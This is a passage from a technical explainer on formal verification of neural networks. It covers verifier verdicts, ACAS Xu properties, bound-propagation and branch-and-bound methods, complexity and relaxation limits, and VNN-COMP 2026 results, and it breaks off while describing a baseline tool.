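# Incomplete formal verification of neural networks as a condition for deployment

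## What a neural network verifier is asked and what it can answer

Formal verification of neural networks is the use of mathematical proof to show that a network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precise claim about it, attempts such a proof, and returns "proved", "violated" (with an input for which the claim fails) or "unknown". Researchers have tried verifiers on aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers and models of power grids. A regulator or developer could make the proof a condition of deployment. The hard case would then be "unknown", because the network may well have the required property even though the verifier failed to prove it.

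### The network and the question

Training a network adjusts a large set of numbers, its weights and biases. Once training stops, those numbers are fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function f from a list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. In the simplest design, the function consists of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a bias to each, and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns a vector v into ReLU(Wv + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

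f has so few ingredients that one can sometimes prove things about it by hand. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind one of the best-known early verifiers, uses as its running example a tiny network whose output always equals its input. One network of this kind computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x). If x is zero or positive, the second term is zero and x remains. If x is negative, the first term is zero, leaving −(−x), which is x. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, which no number of trial runs could do. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases.

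The general question has two parts, an input region D and a set S of allowed outputs. The property to prove is:

for every x in D, f(x) lies in S.

In practice, users ask a verifier whether a property can fail rather than whether it always holds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal meaning to the language in which most verifiers accept queries, where a query asks whether any input meets a list of conditions. The user writes down the conditions for a failure. If no input meets them, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. This is why competitions use "unsat" for a proved property and "sat" for a violated one.

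Most of the literature concerns one property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, such as a photograph, within a radius ε if it assigns every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε the same class as x₀. The norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so these inputs form a box around the photograph. A classifier normally picks the class with the highest score, so the property amounts to a set of inequalities requiring the original class's score minus each other class's score to be at least zero throughout the box. A typical radius for small colour images is 1/255, which lets each of 3,072 pixel values change by up to one brightness step.

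Local robustness does not imply correctness. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and continues to do so under every small change to the image, is locally robust at that image. The choice of radius also matters. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) points out that robustness within a negligible radius is little evidence of real robustness, while a large radius may include images that a sensible classifier should label differently.

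### ACAS Xu

The standard example in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which is awkwardly large for certified avionics. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing θ and relative heading ψ, and the two speeds, v for the aircraft itself and w for the intruder. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

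Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third says, in words, that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

for every x = (ρ, θ, ψ, v, w) with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960,
f₁(x) > min(f₂(x), f₃(x), f₄(x), f₅(x)),

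where f₁ is the score for "clear of conflict". The heading condition means that the two aircraft fly almost exactly towards each other. At those speeds they close the horizontal gap in under a second, so the region is a thin slice of all possible encounters. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which they applied it, in just under eight hours of computing.

The same networks still serve as a benchmark in an annual contest in which research groups enter their verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 186 questions, covering the first four properties for all 45 networks and the other six for one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

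### Verdicts and errors

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true property it is asked to check.

| Error | The property is in fact | The verifier answers | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | false | "proved" | soundness |
| False alarm | true | "violated" or "unknown" | completeness |

Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, since a program can be sound by always answering "unknown" and complete by always answering "proved". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that a search for counterexamples becomes complete, but not sound, if it reports success whenever it finds none. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, works roughly this way. It samples inputs, optimises from the promising ones, and may report "unsat" based on the results. Its developer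 calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition's scoring discourages this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and "unknown" scores zero, so a tool gains by guessing only if it is right more than about 94 percent of the time.

A false alarm is easier to catch when the verifier returns "violated" than when it returns "unknown", because anyone can check the alleged counterexample by running it through the network. False alarms are therefore usually "unknown" results.

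The definition of completeness also implicitly assumes unlimited time. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Splitting naively on every neuron of an ACAS Xu network would give 2³⁰⁰ cases. Their own procedure is complete in theory and prunes nearly all of those cases, but it still ran out of time on four of the 45 networks for the first property and on the single network for the seventh. A complete verifier that hits its time limit can only report "unknown", and the competition scores a timeout, a crash and an "unknown" alike. Meng and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time, in which designers usually give up one to keep the other two.

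An incomplete verifier, in the strict sense, is a sound one that may answer "unknown" about a true property however long it runs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, is an example. It searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on what the network can output. If the bounds are too loose, it answers "unknown", and more time would not help. The label "incomplete" is a poor guide to how often a verifier answers "unknown". *E-Globe* (2026) presents a formally incomplete verifier that settles nearly all the instances its developers tried. A more useful measure for anyone who has to act on the verdicts is the decided share, the fraction of questions that a verifier answers with "proved" or "violated" within the time limit.

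### Abstentions, tests and statistical guarantees

An "unknown" is a verifier's output about a whole region of inputs, and the network still returns a class for every input in that region. This differs from an abstention, in which the deployed system itself declines to classify a single input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a classifier that runs many noisy copies of an image through a network, counts the votes, and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it abstained on 12 percent of images when it used 100 copies of each and on 1 percent when it used 10,000.

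A clean test record is not a proof either. Certification work on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters before anyone verified its networks, but Katz and colleagues judged that insufficient because faulty inputs can lie between the simulated ones. Deliberate attacks find more counterexamples than random tests do, but they also miss some. SoundnessBench, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, consists partly of questions with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. So when a search finds no counterexample, the correct verdict is still "unknown".

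Statistical guarantees are harder to distinguish from proofs, because they are theorems too. Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, replaces a network with a smoothed classifier that returns the class the network gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the top class has probability at least p, with p above one half, then no change to the input of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The guarantee covers every change within that radius, as a verifier's proof would. But p is estimated by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong (at most 0.1 percent in most of their experiments). The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it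 gives no guarantee to a developer who deploys the original network.

Other methods change the question. *BaB-prob* (2025) tries to prove that a classifier keeps its margin with at least a given probability when random noise disturbs the input. A network can pass that check at 99.9 percent and still have counterexamples in the input region.

Conformal prediction is further still from what a verifier is asked. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains how to set aside some data, measure the model's error on each item, and find the margin that would have covered, say, 90 percent of those errors, with a small correction for sample size. Predictions with that margin then contain the true answer at least 90 percent of the time, however bad the model, provided that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. This guarantee holds only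 on average, so all the misses could fall on one rare kind of case, and it no longer applies if an adversary picks the inputs. Two competition tools, NNV and n2v, offer a conformal mode, which their developers describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees.

Statistical guarantees are not inferior in general. Smoothing worked on ImageNet when no verifier could handle networks of that size. But a rule that accepts statistical guarantees allows a set rate of error, so it differs from a rule that requires proof.

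### The gate and its five premises

Under the rule that demands proof, here called the gate, the developer first fixes the network, a list of required properties and a time limit, then runs a sound verifier on each property. The system goes into use only if every verdict is "proved", so a single "violated" or "unknown" blocks it. The gate can fail by accepting a system that lacks a required property (a false pass) or by refusing one that has them all (a false refusal). The argument that the gate is still workable rests on five premises.

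1. Verdicts come often enough. The gate needs a proof of every property, so a high decided share can still end in refusal. Katz and colleagues settled 166 of their 171 questions about ACAS Xu, or 97 percent. The system consists of all the networks together, and the five timeouts alone would have blocked it.

2. "Proved" is true of the deployed system. Most verifiers reason about f as a function of real numbers, while the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that the two can behave differently. In the new query language of Roy and colleagues, a user can permit real-number reasoning, but only by accepting that the answer may not hold for the network as it runs.

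3. The properties capture the harm. Reluplex found counterexamples to the second ACAS Xu property on 35 networks, and the behaviour turned out to be acceptable; the property had asked for too much. The opposite mistake is more worrying. All ten properties concern advisories, and Katz and colleagues left to later work the proof that an aircraft which follows the advisories avoids a collision.

4. Refusing on "unknown" is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that the property holds when the verdict is "unknown", B the benefit of deploying a system that has it, and H the net harm of deploying one that lacks it. Compared with leaving things as they are, refusal pays when (1 − q)H > qB. At q = 0.95 the harm must be more than 19 times the benefit. That is plausible for a collision-avoidance system and much less so for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

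5. The rule holds up in practice. People choose the regions, the radii and the time limits, and a developer whose release depends on a proof has a reason to choose ones that go through. Around one test point, Reluplex found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025. A developer who published only the second result would be telling the truth and misleading the reader. Retraining adds a further burden, since it changes the weights and the old proofs no longer apply.

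## How verifiers compute, and where "unknown" comes from

The gate's first premise is that verdicts come often enough, which depends on how verifiers produce them. Almost all current verifiers compute a bound, a number that the network's output never exceeds in the input region. If the bound is within the property's limit, the verdict is "proved". If not, either the property is false or the bound is too loose, and the bound alone doesn't show which. The verifier can then search for a counterexample or try to compute a tighter bound. If neither works, the verdict is "unknown".

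A network with two neurons can show where loose bounds come from. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, both neurons compute ReLU(x), and the output is y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the neurons' values. These values are always equal, so y is always 0. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this network as a toy example. Suppose a developer needs to prove two properties, that y is at most 0.7 and that y is at most 0.1. Both are true, but several standard methods fail to prove one or both.

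### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. If the values entering a layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the layer's weighted sums lie between

Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the limits after the ReLU are the ReLU of the limits before it. The verifier repeats these steps up to the output, at roughly the cost of running the network twice.

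In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y = h₁ − h₂ between −1 and 1. With an upper bound of 1, both properties come out "unknown". The error arises in the subtraction, which allows h₁ = 1 together with h₂ = 0, even though h₁ = 1 requires x = 1 and h₂ = 0 requires x to be zero or negative.

### Linear bounds and the triangle

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection to the input. Its limits are linear functions of x, so terms in x can cancel. Weighted sums are linear already, and only the ReLUs need an approximation. Let z be the number entering a ReLU, h the number leaving it, and l and u the limits of z over the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive throughout and h = 0. Neurons of either kind are stable and cost no accuracy. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the verifier uses three inequalities:

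h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these lines enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU curve. Its top edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). In the toy network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so the top edge gives h ≤ (x + 1)/2.

A linear program can use all three edges, but solving one for every neuron of a large network is slow. Faster methods keep a single line below the curve, h ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. They then substitute backwards. They begin with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. To get an upper bound, they replace every value that has a positive weight by its upper line and every value that has a negative weight by its lower line. This gives a linear function of the layer before. Once they have repeated the step for each layer, they have

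y ≤ a·x + c for every x in the region.

The largest value of the right-hand side over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths εᵢ is a·x̂ + Σ|aᵢ|εᵢ + c. The limits l and u of a hidden neuron come from the same calculation with that neuron in place of the output. A loose bound in an early layer therefore makes the bounds in later layers looser still, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

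CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods from 2018 and 2019, both work like this. For the toy network, h₁ has weight 1 and h₂ has weight −1, which gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x.

The maximum for x between −1 and 1 is 1/2 + |1/2 − α|. CROWN and DeepPoly use a fixed rule that sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower lines. Here the areas are equal, and both choices give a bound of 1, which is no better than the interval bound. Setting α to 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5, and any α from 0.3 to 0.7 is enough to prove that y is at most 0.7.

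α-CROWN finds such a slope by optimisation. It treats the slope of each unstable neuron as an adjustable number and changes all of them together by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Starting from α = 0 in the toy network, the bound is 1 − α until α reaches 0.5, so every step upwards improves it. All slopes between 0 and 1 give valid bounds, which means that the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false "proved". The price is many passes through the network in place of one.

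The older methods Fast-Lin and DeepZ give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), which is exactly 0.5 here, so they get this example right without any search. Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and DeepPoly verify more overall, so this success is luck, but it shows that a method that is better on average is not better on every question.

No choice of slope brings the bound below 0.5. At x = 0 the triangles permit h₁ = 0.5 together with h₂ = 0, so the relaxation allows y = 0.5. A verifier that runs x = 0 through the actual network gets y = 0, so this candidate counterexample is spurious. The property "y is at most 0.1" remains "unknown". More gradient steps would not change that, nor would a better solver for the linear program, whose exact answer is also 0.5.

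### Splitting into cases

Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this. In the left half, both neurons are inactive, so y = 0 − 0. In the right half, both are active, so y = x − x and the terms cancel. The bound is 0 in each half, which proves both properties.

| Method | Upper bound on y | "At most 0.7" | "At most 0.1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Intervals, region cut at 0 | 1 | unknown | unknown |
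| Linear bounds, slope 0 or 1 | 1 | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds, optimised slope | 0.5 | proved | unknown |
| Linear bounds, region cut at 0 | 0 | proved | proved |

The cut does not improve the interval bound, because h₁ and h₂ still range from 0 to 1 in the right half. Narrower slices do improve it. A slice of width w in the right half gives a bound of w, so proving that y is at most 0.1 takes ten slices there and one on the left, but no finite number of slices proves that y is at most 0.

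Branch and bound turns splitting into a general procedure. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound proves the property, it stops. If the relaxation yields a candidate counterexample that also violates the property in the real network, it stops and reports "violated". Otherwise it splits the problem in two and treats each part the same way, until it has proved the property for every part, found a violation or run out of time. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a network of four ReLU neurons and the property that the output plus 14 is never negative. The first lower bound on that sum is −7, which is too low to prove the property. After four splits and nine computed bounds, the verifier has proved the property in all five final cases, and therefore for the whole problem.

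Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons would have meant 16 cases. Each unstable neuron can be in two states, so adding one can double the number of combinations. With 20 unstable neurons there can be about a million, and with 40 about a trillion. Branch and bound can avoid most of these by closing cases early. If it closes a case after five splits, it skips all further splits of that case. But it can't always close cases early. Mao and colleagues describe a network that performs an ordinary task, computing the largest of d inputs between 0 and 1, with one unstable neuron for each input after the first. A verifier that relaxes neurons one at a time needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases to find the exact maximum, because each split leaves two smaller copies of the same problem.

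Verifiers can divide a problem by splitting on an input or on a neuron. Input splitting cuts the range of one input, as in the toy example. It suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each range once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For networks with this many inputs, verifiers usually split on a neuron, with z ≥ 0 in one case and z ≤ 0 in the other. PyRAT, which took third place in VNN-COMP 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

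A ReLU verifier can be complete because it can split neurons until every one has a fixed state. The network is then linear in each case, and a linear program gives the exact answer. Splitting a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, at some value of z narrows its range and improves the approximation, but each piece is still curved. If the network's output comes right up to the limit that the property sets, the verifier can keep splitting without end.

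### Making each split count

A split on a neuron supplies a new fact about the inputs, and a good part of recent progress consists of better ways to use it. Take the mirror-image property for the toy network, that y is at least −0.1, and split on the first neuron. In the case x ≥ 0 we have h₁ = x. If the verifier keeps the old triangle for the second neuron, it gets

y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2.

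The minimum over the original region is −1, at x = −1, which is an input that the split has ruled out. β-CROWN brings the new fact into the bound by means of a multiplier β ≥ 0. When x ≥ 0, the term −βx is never positive, so

y ≥ (x − 1)/2 − βx

also holds for every input in this case. Over the original region, the minimum of the right-hand side is −1/2 − |1/2 − β|. Gradient steps on β lead to β = 0.5 and a bound of −0.5. The whole calculation keeps the form of linear bound propagation, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once, with no call to a general-purpose solver.

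The new bound of −0.5 still does not prove the property, because the triangle for the second neuron still stretches from −1 to 1, although that neuron is always active in this case too. Recomputing every neuron's limits after every split would fix this, but it is slow, and hard problems have millions of cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three hidden layers and up to 1,600 unstable neurons, where a full recomputation can take ten seconds per case.

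Their solution is to shrink the input box. Suppose that a split implies g·x + d ≤ 0, where g is a list of coefficients and d a number. For each input i with gᵢ > 0, this means that

xᵢ ≤ (−d − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (gⱼx̂ⱼ − |gⱼ|εⱼ))/gᵢ,

and for gᵢ < 0 the same expression is a lower limit on xᵢ. The verifier cuts the box accordingly and puts the new box into the linear formulas that it has already stored for each neuron. In the network with 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds in place of ten. In the toy network the fact is −x ≤ 0, the box shrinks from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], the second neuron becomes stable, and the lower bound on y rises from −0.5 to 0. Zhou and colleagues also have a slower variant that leaves the box alone and tightens the limits of selected neurons directly, with one multiplier for each fact.

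Clipping can eliminate whole cases. If g·x + d is positive even at its minimum over the box, no input satisfies the fact, so the verifier can drop the case. A bound that fails to prove a property over the whole box may still prove it over part of the box. With the poor slope α = 0, the toy network's upper bound is y ≤ (x + 1)/2, which proves that y is at most 0.7 only for x up to 0.4. That leaves the inputs from 0.4 to 1 to check, where both neurons are active and y = 0.

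In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, the slower variant reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million on the ACAS Xu benchmark, and from 142 million to 5.3 million on a benchmark of neural controllers. The number of proofs barely changed, rising from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and staying at 40 for the controllers. On a third benchmark, the slower variant halved the number of cases but took longer in total because each case needed more work. The gain was clearer on problems the verifier had not been able to solve before. For a model of a small drone, the verifier without clipping had not finished a stability proof after three days. With clipping, it finished in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases. Kaulen and colleagues report that the method was new in α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 competition.

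Cutting planes tighten the relaxation itself. Each is an inequality that holds for every real input but rules out some impossible combination of neuron values that the relaxation allows. In the toy network, the cutting plane h₁ ≤ h₂ rules out h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0, which lowers the upper bound on y to 0 without any split. Helpful inequalities are much harder to find in a large network. α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2026, finds them with two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, as Ladner and colleagues describe. On one benchmark with at most 29 provable properties, Zhou and colleagues report 20 proofs with β-CROWN alone, 25 with BICCOS, and 27 with BICCOS and clipping together.

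For smaller networks α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch δ, equal to 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

This description is exact. If δ may also take values between 0 and 1, eliminating it leaves the inequality h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which gives the top edge of the triangle. The triangle therefore comes from dropping the requirement that each neuron be either on or off, and each split restores that requirement for one neuron.

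### Why exact verification is hard

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the doubling? Probably not for all networks. Katz and colleagues showed this with a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT puzzle consists of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to set each variable to 0 or 1 so that every clause is true. A small network can check a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ by computing

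1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The expression 1 − x handles "not x". If the output is the sum over n clauses, it reaches n exactly when all of them are true. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Network inputs are continuous, however, so three terms of one third would also satisfy the clause. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues added the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for each input, with a small ε. The 2017 version required its value to lie between 0 and ε, but every x from 0 to 1 meets that condition. Requiring the value to equal ε works, because only x = 0 and x = 1 produce it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, report that Katz and colleagues later repaired this part of the proof, and offer a repair of their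 own. They also close a gap in the other half, which has to show that the problem is no harder than NP. The original proof guessed a counterexample and checked it, but did not show that some counterexample is short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the remaining linear program, which yields a short counterexample whenever any counterexample exists.

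The theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange strengthen it. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even for networks whose weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs there are, because the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive.

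Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so a violation always has short evidence, namely the input that causes it, but the absence of a violation may not. Unless NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists expect, any general proof system leaves some true properties without a short proof. A verifier could not report "proved" for those properties in reasonable time, even if it happened to choose the best splits. This is a disadvantage for a gate that accepts only "proved".

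All these results assume exact arithmetic, rational weights, and conditions written as linear inequalities. They concern the worst case over all networks, so they don't show how hard it is to verify a particular network.

### What relaxations cannot do

Fast incomplete verifiers escape NP-hardness by accepting loose bounds. A second group of theorems concerns how loose these must be.

Mao and colleagues summarise two earlier results on interval bounds. In 2020 Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function made of linear pieces, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that tolerance. In 2022 Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for at least one such function, no finite ReLU network that computes it exactly has exact interval bounds. Intervals can therefore work well if someone builds the network to suit them, but there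 is no reason to expect this of a network trained only for accuracy.

Salman and colleagues found the corresponding limit for the triangle. Their framework covers every method that replaces each activation function separately with a convex shape over its range. They proved that there is a limit to how tight a bound these methods can give, which they call the convex relaxation barrier, and that the main alternative approach, solving the dual optimisation problem, has the same limit. For the toy network, the limit is the bound of 0.5, which no solver can improve without changing the relaxation.

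"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" tests whether the barrier matters in practice by solving the relaxation exactly for a range of networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. For a small classifier of handwritten digits trained on adversarial examples, an attack at radius 0.1 caused errors on 16 percent of test images. A fast approximate method left 71 percent of the images uncertified, and solving the relaxation exactly still left 62 percent, which closed only a small part of the gap between the uncertified share and the attack's 16 percent. Some of the remaining gap may be real failures that the attack missed. However, a solver that analysed the network itself exactly, with an hour for each image, reduced the uncertified share to 34 percent, so at least 27 of the 62 percentage points were due to the relaxation.

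The barrier applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately and treat it as a function of one number, z, as the triangle does. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) instead relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, as a function of all the values in that sum. This gives a tighter shape that still involves one neuron at a time, and the method verified significantly more properties for a modest increase in computing. It would not help with the toy network, where each neuron has only one input.

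Relaxing several neurons together does help there. The smallest convex set that contains all real combinations of x, h₁ and h₂ has h₁ = h₂ throughout, so the bound is 0. Mao and colleagues asked whether this approach can remove the barrier completely if the verifier has enough computing power, and they proved that it cannot. Their construction is simple enough to follow by hand. Let x run from −1 to 1 and let the first layer compute u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). The point (u₁, u₂) moves along a bent path, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (2, 1). Let the later layers compute

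2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|.

On the path, this is never less than 1. But the smallest convex set containing the path includes the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 1), whose midpoint is (1, 0.5), where the value is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time must include that midpoint, even if it treats all the neurons in the layer jointly and perfectly. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0, while the true minimum is 1, and multiplying the output by a large number makes the error arbitrarily large.

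Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues show that for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100 percent, the relaxation is inexact for some network. They build this network by separating its two parts with layers that only copy their input, adding enough of them that no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both parts. Relaxing all layers at once is exact, but amounts to solving the original verification problem.

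These theorems show that for any given method, there is a network on which it fails. They don't cover branch and bound, because they allow no splitting. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst order of splits, complete branch and bound never needs more cases with the best layer-by-layer relaxation than with one-neuron relaxations. For the network that computes the largest of d inputs, it needs one case with the layer-by-layer relaxation and 2ᵈ⁻¹ with one-neuron relaxations. However, each layer-by-layer bound takes far more computation.

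They also show that a network whose weights are all zero computes the same function as the toy network, and that plain intervals prove both properties for it at once. Two networks with identical behaviour can thus get different verdicts. Rewriting a network doesn't always help. As Mao and colleagues recount, Baader and co-authors proved in 2024 that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds. With the best layer-by-layer relaxation, every ReLU network does have an equivalent version with exact bounds, but the version in the proof clips the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires already knowing those values. A refusal based on "unknown" therefore depends partly on how the developer happened to write the function, and a developer who is refused could reasonably respond by rewriting the network without changing its behaviour.

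### Worst cases and ordinary cases

None of these theorems predicts how often a verifier will return "unknown" for the networks people want to deploy. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. Verifying the ACAS Xu networks belongs to an NP-complete class of problems but is mostly manageable, because in most of the input region most of their neurons are stable or do not matter for the property.

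Experiments by Salman and colleagues show how much depends on the weights, even between networks with the same size and the same worst case. They trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on adversarial examples, and the exact solver, with its one-hour limit, left 18 percent of the images undecided at radius 0.1. When they trained the same design with a method that rewards tight relaxations, the solver decided every image. For that network, the triangle relaxation alone left 17 percent of images uncertified, close to the 14 percent that really failed.

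The size of the input region also affects how often the result is "unknown". For an ordinarily trained version of the same classifier, the exact solver left 3 percent of the images undecided at radius 0.02 and 41 percent at radius 0.05. A larger box makes more neurons unstable and every triangle wider. It also brings more inputs close to the point where the property fails, so a proof needs tighter bounds while the available bounds get looser. Whoever sets the radius for a deployment gate therefore has much control over the rate of "unknown" verdicts.

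## How often verifiers reach a verdict

The broadest measurement of how often verifiers reach a verdict comes from the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. The best tool decided 94 percent of 3,373 questions, with time limits averaging less than two and a half minutes per question. This looks promising for the gate's first premise, that verdicts come often enough, although the share ranged from 100 percent on some groups of questions to about 60 percent on others and depends heavily on who picked the questions and how.

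### The competition and its main result

A question in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related questions. Research groups, including some that build verifiers, propose the benchmarks. The teams then vote, and every benchmark that at least half of the teams support enters the regular track. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 24 such benchmarks with 467 networks. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which range from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to about 20 minutes for a large image classifier. The limits within one benchmark are supposed to total at most six hours, but two of the 24 exceed that.

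The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. Each team could choose a machine with many processor cores, or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools used a graphics processor. A tool earned 10 points for each correct verdict and lost 150 for each wrong one. The organisers divided each tool's total on a benchmark by the best tool's total on that benchmark, so a benchmark with 12 questions counted as much as one with 1,080.

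For most questions, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it. A "proved" verdict counts as correct if no other tool refutes it.

α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 correct verdicts, of which 1,982 were "proved" and 1,182 "violated". It gave one wrong answer and reached no verdict on the other 208 questions. Vibecheck, a newcomer, decided 3,108 questions (92 percent), PyRAT 2,679 (79 percent) and NeuralSAT 2,637 (78 percent). The totals fall quickly after that, partly because the lower-placed tools entered fewer benchmarks. One benchmark of sentence classifiers supplies nearly a third of all questions, but it does not distort the winner's result much. If every benchmark has equal weight, the average decided share of α,β-CROWN is 93 percent.

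A gate that needs a proof of every property needs a verdict on every property. If each property independently had a 94 percent chance of a verdict, a list of ten would be fully decided 54 percent of the time, and a list of 50 only about 5 percent. In practice, "unknown" verdicts are concentrated in a few benchmarks. α,β-CROWN decided every question on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, while five image-classification benchmarks account for 190 of the 209 questions it failed to settle correctly. It decided 77 percent of the questions on those five and more than 99 percent on the other 19. A developer's chance of passing the gate therefore depends much more on the kind of network and property than on the overall average.

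### What a simple verifier can do

SuperSimple, the minimal tool from the first section, gives an idea of how much of this result needs advanced methods. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a baseline, partly to show what people without specialist knowledge or large computers can expect. It attacks the network with projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps towards a wrong answer. It then computes bounds with CROWN, followed by α-CROWN, without splitting the problem into cases.

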